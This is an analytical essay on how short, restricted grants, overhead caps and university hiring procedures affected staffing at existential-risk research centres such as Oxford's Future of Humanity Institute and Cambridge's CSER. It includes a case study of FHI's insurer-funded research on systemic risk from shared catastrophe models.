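# How short-term funding shapes university centres that study existential risk

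## How university existential-risk centres are set up and paid

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Nuclear war, engineered pandemics and advanced artificial intelligence are the usual examples. Since 2005, a handful of university centres have studied these risks. Most have relied on grants lasting a few years and on gifts from a few large donors, so researchers' jobs have often ended when a grant did.

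### The centres

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) opened at Oxford in 2005 under the philosopher Nick Bostrom, initially for three years, and closed in April 2024. Its host faculty was the Faculty of Philosophy. A host faculty is the university department that employs a centre's staff and must approve its hiring and fundraising.

The cosmologist Martin Rees, the philosopher Huw Price and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge in 2012. They announced it before they had premises or long-term funding, according to an early progress report, *Update on the establishment of Cambridge's Centre for Study of Existential Risk*. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, also led from Cambridge, followed in 2016 with Oxford as a partner. It studies artificial intelligence in general, and existential risk is only part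 of its work.

Oxford's Global Priorities Institute (GPI) ran from 2018 to July 2025. Its *History of GPI* describes a group of philosophers, economists and psychologists who studied how to do the most good, with existential risk as one of several topics. GPI's core mission, meaning the research it was founded to do, was to work out how to rank the world's largest problems.

The founding of the University of Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory, or XLab, is harder to date. Physics Today's *Multidisciplinary teams seek ways to mitigate existential threats* reports that the physicist Daniel Holz founded it "a few years" after CSER was founded, but a University of Chicago Magazine article about a course Holz taught describes the laboratory as still in planning. In 2023 XLab focused mainly on teaching. The Future of Life Institute's grant summary, *The University of Chicago* (2023), lists a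 postdoctoral fellowship, undergraduate courses and a summer research fellowship, and gives active faculty research groups as a later aim.

### From grant to post

A university centre that gets a grant must go through several stages before it can hire someone. The rules of UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the UK's largest public research funder, set out these stages most fully. Private donors ask for less paperwork, but the university's own procedures still apply to their money.

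To apply for a grant, researchers cost the project and justify the amount they request, and the university checks the price. Imperial College London's *Costing and Pricing Policy (ROP 01)*, for instance, bars staff from proposing a price to a funder without internal authorisation. The grant cannot cover the hours spent writing the proposal, because UKRI treats them as part of the university's general running costs. In a small centre, the people writing the proposal are usually researchers whose current grants pay them to do other work.

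If the bid succeeds, the funder makes the award to the university, which has ten working days to accept a UKRI offer and then confirms a start date. A centre can then have money for a post but be unable to fill it, because the host university must also approve the hire. Imperial College London's *Post Award Management Policy (ROP 04)* requires faculty offices to give financial approval for every advert, appointment and contract change for grant-funded staff. Approval could be very slow at Oxford. Sandberg (2024), one of FHI's longest-serving researchers, recalls in his history *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* that releasing one small grant took 308 emails after both the funder and the university had approved it. From 2020 the philosophy faculty froze FHI's fundraising and hiring.

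Jobs at these centres are normally fixed-term, ending on a set date that usually matches the end of the grant behind them. FHI's contracts ran for two or three years, and Sandberg estimates that perhaps 30% of the people hired were offered an extension. He also says that because Oxford made dismissal almost impossible, short contracts let the institute try out unusual candidates and part with those who did not fit. Some of FHI's turnover was therefore deliberate, not a result of short-term funding.

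A UKRI grant cannot pay for travel or salaries after its end date. The university may request a no-cost extension, which gives more time but no more money. Since April 2026, these extensions may total no more than six months, unless the delay comes from illness, parental leave or a similar personal cause, or the circumstances are exceptional. UKRI will not normally grant an extension to finish extra papers or to keep key staff employed until an unrelated grant starts. It also will not pay for redundancy. Under these rules, someone other than the funder has to cover any funding gap, meaning the time between the end of one grant and the start of the next that pays for the same post.

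### Restricted and unrestricted money

A centre's ability to pay staff between grants depends on the kind of money it holds. It can spend a restricted grant only on the project and types of cost named in the award. It can spend unrestricted funding on any of its work, including administration and salaries between grants. A reserve fund is unrestricted money that a centre keeps to cover those salaries. Employing a researcher who costs £60,000 a year through a five-month gap takes £25,000, and a centre with ten restricted grants but no reserve may be unable to pay even that.

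Core staff, the managers, administrators and fundraisers who keep a centre running, face the same difficulty more permanently. Project funders tend to assume the university already supplies administration. The university's finance office will process a centre's invoices, but it will not look for new donors. The Centre for Science and Policy's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER)*, a staff list from Cambridge, shows one common arrangement. It includes an "Academic Programme Manager" and an "Academic Project Manager" alongside the research associates, and these titles tie management to programmes and projects.

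The University of Oxford's *Donations* defines a gift as a voluntary transfer over which the donor keeps no control, and a grant as a sponsor's award for specific research studies. Under the university's *Donor Charter*, it spends undesignated donations on whatever it judges will best advance its academic priorities. A donor who wants a centre to decide how to spend a gift must therefore restrict the gift to that centre but leave its purpose open. Mission-aligned donors, who give because they share the centre's aim of reducing existential risk, are the most likely to do this.

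A funder that shares a centre's aims may still not commit to it for long. Good Ventures' *University of Chicago — Existential Risk Laboratory Fellowship Program (2025)* (2025) records support for the Chicago laboratory in May 2025, following an award in June 2024, and an earlier Good Ventures page records support in May 2023, following an award in June 2022. Good Ventures thus made roughly one funding decision a year, even though it plainly liked the work. Sandberg concludes from FHI's experience that long-term funding with fewer restrictions on topic is worth more than big funding.

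### Overhead and who pays it

Overhead is the part of a grant that pays for the university's shared costs, such as buildings and administration. Direct costs are what the project itself spends, mostly on salaries and travel. Suppose a donor funds £400,000 of direct costs and caps overhead at 10% of that amount. The university receives £40,000 towards shared costs. If it estimates those costs at 40% of direct costs, or £160,000, it is £120,000 short.

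Caps of this size are common among funders of existential-risk research. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *CLR Fund*, which supports work on risks of suffering on a vast scale, limits universities' overhead to 10% of direct costs. So does Coefficient Giving's *Policy on Indirect Costs*. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, was FHI's most important funder. Because the limit is a percentage of direct costs rather than of the whole grant, a $110 grant may include $10 of overhead, but in a $100 grant the same $10 would be about 11% of the remaining $90 and exceed the cap.

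Public funders use a different formula. UKRI normally pays 80% of the full economic cost (direct costs plus overhead), and the university agrees to cover the other 20%. In the example above, the full cost is £560,000, so UKRI would pay £448,000 and the university would have to find £112,000, about as much as it would with the capped donor.

The comparison depends heavily on the overhead rate, and 40% may be low for a British university. *Research funding*, an undated guide for staff at Oxford Brookes University, gives a rate of roughly £75,000 a year for each full-time researcher, whatever the salary. If the £400,000 paid for six researcher-years, overhead at that rate would be about £450,000.

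| | Overhead at 40% of direct costs | Overhead at £75,000 per researcher-year |
|---|---|---|
| Direct costs | £400,000 | £400,000 |
| Overhead | £160,000 | £450,000 |
| Full cost | £560,000 | £850,000 |
| University's shortfall, donor with 10% cap | £120,000 | £410,000 |
| University's shortfall, funder paying 80% | £112,000 | £170,000 |

These are illustrations, and universities actually recover less than the 80% rule implies. The Office for Students' *Annual TRAC 2024-25* (2026), the official cost figures for universities in England and Northern Ireland, shows that they recovered 69.8% of the full cost of research funded by the research councils and 55.8% of the cost of research funded by UK charities. The rate for industry was 76.5%, but that category includes overseas charities, so it doesn't show what universities recover from American foundations with a 10% cap. Across all research,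 the rate was 66.6%. UKRI's *Research financial sustainability* (2026) attributes part of the shortfall to applicants trimming their costs, and universities offering extra money of their own, to look competitive. *Invisible Obligations* (Vorley, Roper and Nelles, 2026) adds equipment costs and inflation to these causes, and also discusses the hidden costs of applying.

Research England, which distributes block grants to English universities, pays them extra in proportion to their research income from charities. Its *2026 to 2027 grant data tables* put Oxford's share at £37.3 million. Many existential-risk grants do not qualify, because the charity must generally have made its award through open competition and peer review, and Research England's *QR charity support fund technical guide* counts income from UK-based charities. A grant that an American foundation makes after private talks with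 a centre's director would earn the university nothing under this scheme.

A host faculty can thus lose money on a grant that its centre regards as a windfall. This gives the faculty a financial reason for caution, but it does not explain what happened at Oxford, where Sandberg attributes the hiring freezes to the faculty's limited administrative capacity. The two causes are hard to separate because overhead pays for administrators. The UKRI formula applies at both Oxford and Cambridge. The Chicago laboratory works under American rules, but the donors' caps apply to universities in both countries.

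### Why academic funders avoid the subject

Centres would depend less on private donors if ordinary academic funders paid for the work. Sandberg writes that such funders prefer research with high prestige, a known track record, a clear target and a clear disciplinary home, and that FHI began with none of these. He presents this as common knowledge, not a measured finding, but existential risk research does seem to fall short on each count.

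By his account, many of FHI's topics once drew open ridicule. A new centre has no track record, and in this field even an established one has only a partial record, because nobody can check an estimate of the chance of human extinction against past cases. Bostrom wrote in FHI's first progress report, in 2006, that the institute pursued "an opportunistic research agenda", working wherever new insight promised the greatest benefit. That is a reasonable way to explore a new subject, but it is hard to fit into a grant application. UKRI requires a university to consult it before changing the fundamental question of a funded project. FHI also found it nearly impossible to arrange senior posts for people whose field belonged to a faculty other than philosophy.

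A few academic funders have supported existential-risk centres. The Leverhulme Trust, a British charity that funds research across the disciplines, paid for the Cambridge centre named after it, and the European Research Council funded an FHI project on decisions under radical uncertainty. Both awards came after FHI had been publishing for about a decade and after Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* had become a bestseller in 2014. This suggests that academic funders object more to the subject's newness than to the subject itself, so new centres may still struggle to win their support.

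Young centres have had two ways round the problem. One is to find a mission-aligned donor, as FHI did in the technology writer James Martin and CSER did in Tallinn. The other is to apply for money to study a mainstream risk, such as financial or insurance risk, that established academic fields, insurers or governments already study. A centre may then do work outside its core mission mainly because a funder pays for it. Sandberg recalls that in FHI's early years researchers sometimes took on less relevant topics "just to pay the bills". Such work may still bring prestige and a new audience, but the main dispute is whether these are worth the time. Some groups have eventually left the university instead and become independent organisations, known as spin-outs, as FHI's programme on the governance of artificial intelligence did in 2021.

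### What the evidence can show

First-hand accounts are the best source on how a rule worked day to day and why a director accepted or refused a grant. They cannot show how the same people would have done with steadier funding, and their writers have reputations to protect. Sandberg warns that his own history is biased and incomplete. Case studies of single projects can show what a contract required and what it produced, but projects with good records are seldom typical.

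Grant records give amounts, dates and stated purposes, but they are less informative about what happened afterwards. For example, a list of awards would not show that a large part of Open Philanthropy's 2018 grant to FHI remained unspent because of the hiring freezes. Publication records show what a centre's researchers wrote about and who cited it, but not the papers they gave up in order to write grant applications.

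Comparing centres that closed with centres that continued gives only weak evidence of what would have happened otherwise. There are about five centres, and they differ in university, donor and subject, so a comparison can discredit a simple explanation more easily than it can establish one. Surveys and natural experiments on scientists in general have larger samples. In a natural experiment, chance or an arbitrary rule decides which of a group of similar researchers get funding, so comparing them gives an estimate of the funding's effect. But most of the scientists in these studies work in established fields, often in laboratories, and the results may not apply to a centre with a dozen philosophers and economists. Formal models can show when a grant outside a centre's core mission is worth the time it takes, given the value of that time and the chance that the grant leads to others. Those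 quantities have to be estimated from the other kinds of evidence, and most of the detailed evidence comes from FHI, which was older than the other centres and had an unusually bad relationship with its faculty.

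## First-hand accounts of staffing on short grants

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh managed FHI from 2011 and later became CSER's founding executive director. At the end of December 2013, he described FHI's staffing in unusual detail in an online discussion where donors were deciding whether to support it or one of several other organisations. *A conversation with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh on 24 April 2014* (Beckstead, 2014) covers many of the same points and gives more exact figures.

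Both times Ó hÉigeartaigh was addressing possible donors, who would be more likely to give if FHI looked short of money. Beckstead was an FHI research fellow himself and warned readers that he might have asked easy questions. Both accounts come from Ó hÉigeartaigh, so their close agreement shows only that he was consistent. However, he told the donors in December that he would be very reluctant to see too much money diverted to FHI from organisations with fewer sources of income, which a manager set on exaggerating FHI's needs would be unlikely to volunteer.

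### What the grants paid for

Ó hÉigeartaigh estimated that academic and industry grants supplied about 80% of FHI's income in late 2013, and philanthropy the other 20%. Beckstead put the annual budget at about £700,000, which paid for nine researchers, two project managers and an administrator. Most of the money came from two large projects, one ending in August 2015 and the other in April 2016. FHI had no guaranteed grant income after that.

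Sandberg also attributes a fifth of FHI's funding between 2005 and 2016 to private donors, another fifth to the reinsurer Amlin, and 60% to the Oxford Martin School. Amlin's collaboration with FHI was paying some salaries by 2013. James Martin, who had paid for the school, promoted FHI on his visits to Oxford. Much of what Ó hÉigeartaigh counted as academic funding therefore probably began as a gift from someone who liked the institute's work. FHI depended less on sceptical academic funders than the 80% figure implies, although the school's money still came in rounds of a few years.

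Ó hÉigeartaigh said that an academic application had to be "lean and tight" to succeed. It typically covered researchers' salaries, perhaps a workshop, and as little administration as possible. He told Beckstead that a researcher cost FHI about £55,000 a year in salary, pension, rent and bare essentials, or about £77,000 with travel, conferences and a share of administration and supervision. If grants had paid only the lower figure for all nine researchers, FHI would have had to find another £198,000 a year, more than the roughly £140,000 that philanthropy brought in. Real grants paid some of these extra costs, so the true gap was smaller. But philanthropic money also had to pay for public outreach, thesis prizes, visitors and the search for more funding.

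Philanthropy gave researchers more choice of topic. A donation from Alexander Tamas paid for Daniel Dewey's work on AI safety. According to Beckstead, Dewey and Bostrom could spend almost all their time on what they thought most important. Their colleagues could largely do the same, but under "fairly substantial constraints" from institutional funders. Ó hÉigeartaigh had told the donors in December that several researchers were spending quite a bit of their time on less relevant work to satisfy a funder.

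### Too few core staff

In 2012 Ó hÉigeartaigh was FHI's staff manager, fundraiser, grant writer, media manager, administrator, conference organiser, research strategist, networker and project manager, as well as doing research. A blog post from that year, *Room for more funding at the Future of Humanity Institute*, reports that he was working overtime to cover for a missing administrator. Bostrom also lost research time to management and to routine tasks an assistant could have done. Ó hÉigeartaigh thought that universities expect a centre's director to manage it, whereas FHI wanted Bostrom to concentrate on research.

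Matters improved in 2013, when industry money paid for an academic project manager and an office administrator who was also Bostrom's assistant. FHI grew from four or five staff when Ó hÉigeartaigh arrived in 2011 to 13 by the end of 2013, when it also had three active collaborators. He still regarded core staff as a bottleneck, though he conceded that FHI had more of them per researcher than a traditional academic unit. He explained that FHI did far more outreach, policy work and hosting of visitors than most philosophy institutes.

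FHI could clearly raise money, since it nearly tripled in size in under three years, but it could fund researchers more easily than the people who supported them. Some overlap between research and support work may have helped. Sandberg writes that most of FHI's really successful operations staff joined in its discussions and paper-writing, and he advises any successor to hire curious people for operations posts.

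Staff remained overstretched later in the decade, even with larger and less restricted grants. The journalist Tom Ough, in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* (2024), interviewed former staff and reports that Tanya Singh, who held several senior operations jobs, sometimes worked 22-hour days. After she left in June 2022, the faculty seconded a part-time administrator who covered a fraction of her hours. Restricted grants explain the shortage of core staff around 2012 fairly well, but university procedures and the hiring freeze of 2020 are more likely causes of the later shortage.

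It is harder to judge how much research Bostrom lost to administration. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who led FHI's programme for early-career researchers, resigned in August 2021. In his resignation letter, which he later showed to Ough, he wrote that Bostrom delegated badly and put his own research ahead of FHI's relationship with the university. Ó hÉigeartaigh was describing a much smaller institute eight years earlier, so both men may be right. But if Cotton-Barratt is right, FHI wanted to relieve its director of some administrative work that only a director could do well.

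### The reserve fund

Armstrong and Sandberg ran out of grant money in 2012. FHI paid them from its unrestricted funds while it looked for new grants, and Ó hÉigeartaigh later said that this had used up the reserve fund. His recollection is reliable on the main point, because *Room for more funding at the Future of Humanity Institute* described the arrangement while it was in place.

By the end of 2013 he was trying to rebuild the fund, and the money for several more researchers was due to run out in late 2014. He gave the donors a rough order of priority for new gifts:

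1. the reserve fund
2. projects that academic funders seldom support, such as thesis prizes and a summer school
3. core activities, including administration and fundraising
4. a research assistant for the senior researchers
5. more researchers, or money to release existing ones from work outside the core mission

FHI put researchers last among its priorities for donations because it could usually get a grant for a researcher but not for a funding gap. The order also depended on the size of the gift. A few thousand pounds could keep an existing researcher for another month or two, while a new post might be possible only with full funding. Ó hÉigeartaigh added that a reserve could help FHI win grants, because it could offer part of the reserve towards the cost of a larger project, and reviewers apparently liked this.

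In April 2014 FHI had about £100,000 in reserve and general-purpose funds, and wanted another £50,000. At £55,000 a year each, £100,000 would support three researchers through a six-month gap, with a little left over. That might be enough for occasional gaps, but two projects supplied most of FHI's income, and the end of either could have left more than three people without a salary at once. Ó hÉigeartaigh told Beckstead that gaps needed covering "quite frequently", though the only case he described involved two researchers.

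Open Philanthropy (2017) found much the same problem three years later. By then FHI was spending about £1 million a year, mostly from academic grants that Open Philanthropy called "lumpy and hard to predict". Open Philanthropy gave FHI £1.62 million, of which FHI planned to put £1 million into reserves.

| | Unrestricted reserves | Annual spending | Spending the reserves could cover |
|---|---|---|---|
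| April 2014 | £100,000 | £700,000 | under 2 months |
| Early 2017, before the grant | £327,000 | £1 million | about 4 months |
| Early 2017, after the grant | £1,327,000 | £1 million | about 16 months |

Open Philanthropy expected the grant to let FHI make job offers that did not depend on the result of a pending application, and promise existing staff that their salaries would continue through a funding gap. This supports Ó hÉigeartaigh's account less than it appears to, because Beckstead, who investigated the grant for Open Philanthropy, had interviewed him in 2014 as an FHI colleague, and FHI's staff reviewed the published explanation. Still, Open Philanthropy committed a seven-figure sum, which few donors do on the basis of a persuasive account alone.

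### Whom FHI could hire, and for what

Late in 2012 FHI advertised a post and found four applicants it wanted to hire, but it had money for only one. It hired a second a year later, and another organisation hired a third within a couple of months. Armstrong had said in 2012 that FHI would like to hire Beckstead if it had the funds. In the questions he prepared for the 2014 interview, Beckstead noted that he thought he had been one of the people FHI could not afford.

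Ó hÉigeartaigh expected that if FHI suddenly received £2 million, it would have more trouble finding suitable people, though he thought a more systematic search would solve this. But Sandberg recalls that in the better-funded years that followed, applicants often seemed too focused on narrow topics and not interested enough in linking their research with other people's. So lack of money probably held back hiring when FHI was small, and a lack of suitable candidates probably mattered more as it grew.

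The university also influenced whom FHI appointed. In the early years, when FHI had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom, panels that included outside members of the faculty helped choose them. Sandberg writes that candidates therefore had to produce work that such people could understand. He also says that FHI could not hire anyone without a conventional academic background, and that this sometimes excluded people from under-represented groups. Longer grants would not have changed who sat on the panels, so this part of his account concerns the host university more than the length of the funding.

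Bostrom blamed FHI's scattered research topics on its funding. In an online comment that Sandberg quotes, he wrote that a lack of unrestricted money and of any guarantee of future funding forced FHI "to chase academic funding pots" and do some less relevant work. He was replying to potential donors, and he feared that this work would discourage them from giving. If it did, FHI would have to chase more academic grants and would look even less focused to the next donor.

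That trap is plausible, but Bostrom had an obvious interest in blaming the funding, and the appointment panels could also explain the same papers. Armstrong's testimony is useful because he was one of the researchers concerned. When a reader of *Room for more funding at the Future of Humanity Institute* asked what FHI would do with more money, he answered that it would hire more people, lengthen contracts and free researchers from writing applications and from "slavishly following the requirements" of their grants. He expected this would probably mean more work on risks from AI. Armstrong had joined FHI to work on AI safety, so he may have been generalising from his own preferences.

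### Short contracts as a way of choosing staff

Armstrong wanted longer contracts, but Sandberg defends FHI's short ones as a way to try people out. FHI then offered to keep perhaps 30% of them. He also thinks short contracts favoured people who loved the work over those who were mainly building a career.

FHI's hiring when it had money supports him. In 2018, the year of its largest grant, it launched the Research Scholars Programme, which brought in promising young researchers for two years at a time. It could probably have afforded longer posts by then but chose not to offer them.

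Sandberg's own career shows the weakness of the argument, however. A contract tied to a grant ends when the grant does, however good the researcher is. In 2012 Sandberg was one of two people FHI badly wanted to keep but had no grant to pay for. A centre can use short contracts to choose its staff only if it has the money to keep the people it chooses. On this reading, Sandberg's liking for short contracts is consistent with his preference for long, flexible funding, because an institute with secure money can renew individual contracts on merit or let them expire.

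The 30% figure is a guess from memory, and it does not show how well this worked because Sandberg does not say how many of the others were a poor fit, how many found better jobs and how many left because the money had run out. The people who defend the system also did well under it or ran it. The estimate leaves out any researcher who turned down a two-year post because of a mortgage or a visa. Insecurity may well put off careerists, but it also puts off people who need a secure job, and a centre cannot easily tell from its list of applicants which of them it has lost.

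Sandberg bases his preference for long funding on the time it takes to build up a new field. FHI's best-known work fits the argument. Bostrom began a book on existential risk in 2009, its chapter on AI outgrew the rest, and he published the result as *Superintelligence* in 2014. Those five years were longer than FHI's usual contracts. Yet he finished the book while the institute depended on rounds of funding that lasted a few years each. The Oxford Martin School had supported FHI since 2006 and kept extending or replacing its grants. The book's history may therefore support reliable renewal as much as it supports a single long award.

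### Cambridge and the other centres

CSER's early funding problem was like FHI's but more severe. In April 2014 it had no research programme, and its three founders all had other full-time jobs. Ó hÉigeartaigh was increasing the time he gave CSER from 30% to 80%, which left 20% for his job as FHI's manager. Tallinn had provided £60,000 to start the centre, and another £24,000 paid for Ó hÉigeartaigh's extra hours.

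CSER had a further commitment of £50,000 a year for three years, but Beckstead records that it needed another £20,000 a year before it could employ one postdoctoral researcher. A shortfall of £60,000 over three years was therefore holding up the use of £150,000. Ó hÉigeartaigh thought that even hiring one researcher would have been a poor test of the centre, because it needed a full-time coordinator and at least two postdocs to get going.

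Meanwhile CSER's few staff hours went largely on finding money and supporters. A large application to the European Research Council had narrowly failed. The next big one, for £1.5 million, was due to go to a foundation in late May, with an answer expected in November. Ó hÉigeartaigh said that CSER was already finding more opportunities than it had time to pursue, and wanted £25,000 to £35,000 to hire an assistant project manager for a year. This suggests that the shortage of core staff was not limited to Oxford. But the evidence for both centres comes from him alone, and he was describing CSER before it had properly opened, when almost any new organisation would be short of staff.

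FHI researchers who joined later say little about short grants. Jan Kulveit joined in 2018 and Lewis Hammond in 2019, after the institute had become well funded, and they told Ough mostly about delays and uncertainty in dealing with the university. Their experience cannot confirm or refute what Ó hÉigeartaigh said about 2012.

The Global Priorities Institute belonged to the same Oxford faculty as FHI, and Ough notes that it was still running when FHI closed. He describes it as the more "academically legible" of the two. If academic panels and funders found its work easier to recognise, its researchers may have felt less pressure to change their topics to suit a grant, but a funding gap would still have threatened their salaries.

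## Three cases of funded work outside the core mission

FHI's collaboration with Amlin is the best-documented case of an existential-risk centre taking money to study a mainstream risk. Amlin, a London company that sold insurance and reinsurance (insurance for insurers), paid FHI £0.9 million between 2013 and 2016. FHI had earlier studied human enhancement with European Union money, and a programme on future technology that began in 2011 produced a famous estimate of how many jobs computers could take over. All three projects brought FHI money and people, but it is much less clear that they brought anyone to the subject of existential risk.

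### What Amlin wanted to know

Insurers can price car insurance from past claims, but major hurricanes and earthquakes are too rare for that. Insurers therefore license catastrophe models, which simulate many possible disasters and estimate the damage to insured buildings. An underwriter, the employee who accepts risks and sets their price, combines the model's estimate with claims history and personal judgement.

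Few companies sell these models. *A simulation of the insurance industry* (Heinrich, Sabuco and Farmer, 2019) reproduces a survey of insurers and reinsurers in Bermuda. The share relying on a single vendor's model rose from 39% in 2011 to 59% in 2017, and the share using three vendors fell from 21% to zero.

Amlin asked FHI whether this shared reliance could make many insurers fail at once. Suppose ten insurers each use a model with a one-in-ten chance of badly underestimating hurricane losses. On average, one of them will be wrong whether or not they share a model. But the chance that all ten are wrong together is one in ten billion if their models err independently, and one in ten if they share a model. This is a systemic risk, which comes from how the parts of a system interact rather than from a fault in any single part. The obvious precedent was the financial crisis of 2007–08, when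 similar models used across much of the mortgage industry failed together.

Sandberg (2015) explained in *All models are wrong, some are useful* why insurers' mistakes might coincide even more than their choice of software suggests. A model's output tends to sway its users, who share psychological biases. Competition and regulation also push firms towards the same few products.

The Oxford Martin School's *FHI & Amlin join forces to understand systemic risk* (2013) announced that three full-time researchers and a project leader would work for three years under Bostrom's direction. Sandberg believes the collaboration was the first between Oxford's philosophy department and industry.

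Amlin's £0.9 million came to about £300,000 a year. Ó hÉigeartaigh put the full cost of a researcher at £77,000, so four people would have cost £308,000. The money therefore roughly covered the project's own staff and their share of administration, and left nothing for existential-risk research unless those four people spent some of their time on it.

### The scorecard

The collaboration's main product was *Systemic Risk of Modelling in Insurance*, a November 2015 white paper by the Systemic Risk of Modelling Working Party. Six of the working party's 30 members were Oxford researchers and staff. The rest came mostly from insurers, brokers and model vendors, with one each from the Bank of England and the rating agency Standard & Poor's. The working party traced systemic risk to faults in the models, to the way organisations and markets use them, and to human behaviour. It then turned ten of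 these sources into a scorecard that a company could use to assess itself.

The company scores itself from 0 (safest) to 5 (riskiest) on each factor. It multiplies each score by the factor's weight, adds the results and divides by five. The weights add up to 100, so the final score runs from 0 to 100. The last two columns show an invented company that the working party used as an example.

| Factor | What the company estimates | Weight | Year 0 | Year 1 |
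|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data sources | Share of data from reliable first-hand sources | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| Data granularity | Share of data without the detail the model needs | 9 | 2 | 2 |
| Model diversity | How evenly its results depend on different models | 14 | 3 | 3 |
| Model shopping | Share of models chosen on scientific merit | 9 | 3 | 2 |
| Model market | Share of models with fewer than three possible suppliers | 11 | 5 | 3 |
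| Autopilot | Share of model reports that arrive too often for proper review | 10 | 3 | 3 |
| Asymmetric error checking | Chance that someone carefully checks a normal-looking decision | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| Control of the process | Share of modelling under documented controls | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Risk diversification | How evenly its business is spread across types of risk | 14 | 3 | 4 |
| Market competition | Share of business where prices can fall over 30% below the technical price | 14 | 3 | 3 |
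| Final score | | | 61.6 | 57.8 |

The invented company improves mainly because new vendors enter its market. It loses part of the gain by concentrating its business on fewer types of risk.

Most of the answers are simple percentages, but model diversity and risk diversification require normalised entropy, a measure of evenness. If a company's *n* models have shares *x*₁ to *x*ₙ of the influence on its decisions, the entropy is −(*x*₁ ln *x*₁ + … + *x*ₙ ln *x*ₙ) / ln *n*. This equals 1 if all models count equally and 0 if one model decides everything. The invented company has three models, one five times as influential as each of the others, so the shares are 1/7, 1/7 and 5/7. The entropy is about 0.72, which gives a score of 3.

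To calculate the weights, the working party had almost no data on real industry-wide model failures. It instead combined a simulation built at FHI, a pilot experiment on underwriters and a Delphi exercise, in which experts answer questions in several rounds and revise their answers after seeing everyone else's. The final score is therefore an organised form of expert opinion. The working party said the main benefit would come from making staff think about their habits.

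In a foreword, Amlin's chief underwriting officer, Simon Beale, wrote that firms and regulators could use the scorecard to monitor and manage risk. In the main text, however, the working party thought it would "definitely be unwise" to regulate with the scorecard, because companies would learn to manipulate any score that mattered. It also advised against using the scorecard to compare companies or make decisions.

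### What the research found

*Biased error search as a risk of modelling in insurance* (Beckstead, Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) was an early paper from the collaboration. Biased error search means looking harder for mistakes when a result is surprising than when it is expected. The working party's example was Robert Millikan's measurement of the electron's charge, which was slightly too low. Later physicists approached the right value only gradually because they looked for faults in results far above his and checked results close to his less carefully. If underwriters do the same, errors that confirm what the industry already believes will survive longest. The working party knew of no measurements of how much this matters in insurance.

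Sandberg also ran the pilot experiment on how underwriters use models. The underwriters estimated expected losses with and without a model's output, and with and without the market price. Some scenarios appeared twice to test whether the answers were consistent. After the hurricanes of 2017, MS Amlin, as the company was by then known, reported that underwriters relied on models less than the researchers had feared and tended to ignore the market price. When they had enough other evidence, they also mostly avoided anchoring, the habit of staying too close to the first number they see. These results are encouraging, but they come from a pilot study and were reported by a company with an interest in showing that underwriters are skilled. *The underwriter and the models* (Armstrong, Weick and colleagues, 2017) used real data to examine the same question, looking at how closely underwriters at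 a major reinsurer had followed the models in catastrophe policies written since 2006.

The pilot weakens the claim that underwriters follow models blindly, but it did not test what happens when the whole industry buys the same model. The most detailed work on that question came after the project had left FHI. Heinrich, Sabuco and Farmer, who worked mainly at Oxford's Institute for New Economic Thinking (INET), simulated a market of insurers and reinsurers that used between one and four risk models to decide which contracts to accept. The models were equally good but made different errors.

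Across 400 runs of 4,000 simulated months, the market with one shared model had 4,212 episodes in which more than 10% of firms went bankrupt. The market with four models had 1,561, or 63% fewer. Heinrich and colleagues stress that the market is hypothetical and that they did not fit it to data from real insurers, so the size of the effect may not carry over to real markets. The direction of the effect agrees with FHI's own 2015 simulation and with the arithmetic of shared errors, so the study still gave Amlin a useful answer to its question.

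### Why FHI took the money

Ó hÉigeartaigh told donors in December 2013 that, after a grant ended and FHI failed to win a follow-on, the institute had depended heavily on the insurance project to keep important researchers and core staff. He was replying to someone who had decided to give to FHI that year because it seemed to need an insurance company to keep running. Bostrom had feared that less relevant work would put donors off. This donor instead took the work as a sign of need, though one donor is not much evidence.

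Ó hÉigeartaigh added that FHI would have had good reasons to pursue the project anyway. His case for such work had four parts:

- It kept staff employed.
- It used money that other existential-risk groups could not get.
- It still increased the amount of existential-risk research FHI could do.
- A mainstream topic would earn academic credibility and introduce influential new audiences to existential risk.

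He wrote this seven months into a three-year project, so the last two points in particular were predictions.

### Keeping staff

The argument about staff has the best support. In 2012, FHI emptied its reserve fund to keep Armstrong and Sandberg, who both then worked on the Amlin project. The University of Oxford Philosophy Faculty's staff profile *Anders Sandberg* lists him as the project's senior researcher from 2013.

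Industry money also paid for an academic project manager. This was probably Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who had that title early in the collaboration and was FHI's research director by the time of the white paper. In 2019 he, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall published an estimate of the highest rate at which natural hazards could plausibly cause human extinction. So an insurer's money seems to have helped bring in someone who later did core research.

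The relief was temporary because Amlin's funding had an end date. FHI would have faced the same problem again in 2016 if it had not gained other funders by then.

### Money other groups could not get

Existential-risk organisations compete for a small number of mission-aligned donors, so a gift to one may leave less for another. Ó hÉigeartaigh said he preferred to take money from companies that would otherwise sponsor rugby teams. His argument is strong because Amlin was buying research on its own industry and would be very unlikely to have given the same sum to a charity working on AI. Its £0.9 million was also more than the £760,000 that FHI received in donations from private individuals before 2016.

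He hoped that success would lead to substantial further funding in the same area. More money did follow, but it went to another group. Sandberg writes that FHI's research passed to a collaboration with INET, and Heinrich and colleagues acknowledge that MS Amlin fully supported their work. One of those colleagues, Doyne Farmer, had spoken at the project's first conference in February 2014, according to the Oxford Martin School (2014). FHI had thus helped introduce the sponsor to the group that later took over the subject.

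Sandberg might not call this a loss. He describes FHI's usual approach as starting work on neglected topics, showing that progress was possible and then letting others take over. INET's economists were better placed to build a detailed market simulation than FHI's philosophers. However, the Amlin project led to no obvious further income for FHI. The World Economic Forum's *Anders Sandberg* records that he held a fellowship from another insurer, AXA, to work on robust risk estimation, but nothing connects that award to Amlin.

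### Time for existential-risk research

Ó hÉigeartaigh conceded that the project diverted some staff time, but argued that it still substantially increased FHI's existential-risk research. A researcher who spent half the week on insurance could still spend the other half on existential risk, and FHI would lose that time if the researcher left. He also hoped to bring in replacements later and free some of the original staff from the project completely.

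Three full-time researchers and a leader were a large diversion for an institute with about nine researchers. Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, co-wrote both the paper on error search and the study of reinsurance policies. MS Amlin's *Calculating risk*, an article for insurance readers, says Sandberg spent three years trying to understand underwriters and their models. The article is promotional and Sandberg had other projects, so three years is an upper limit on the time he spent.

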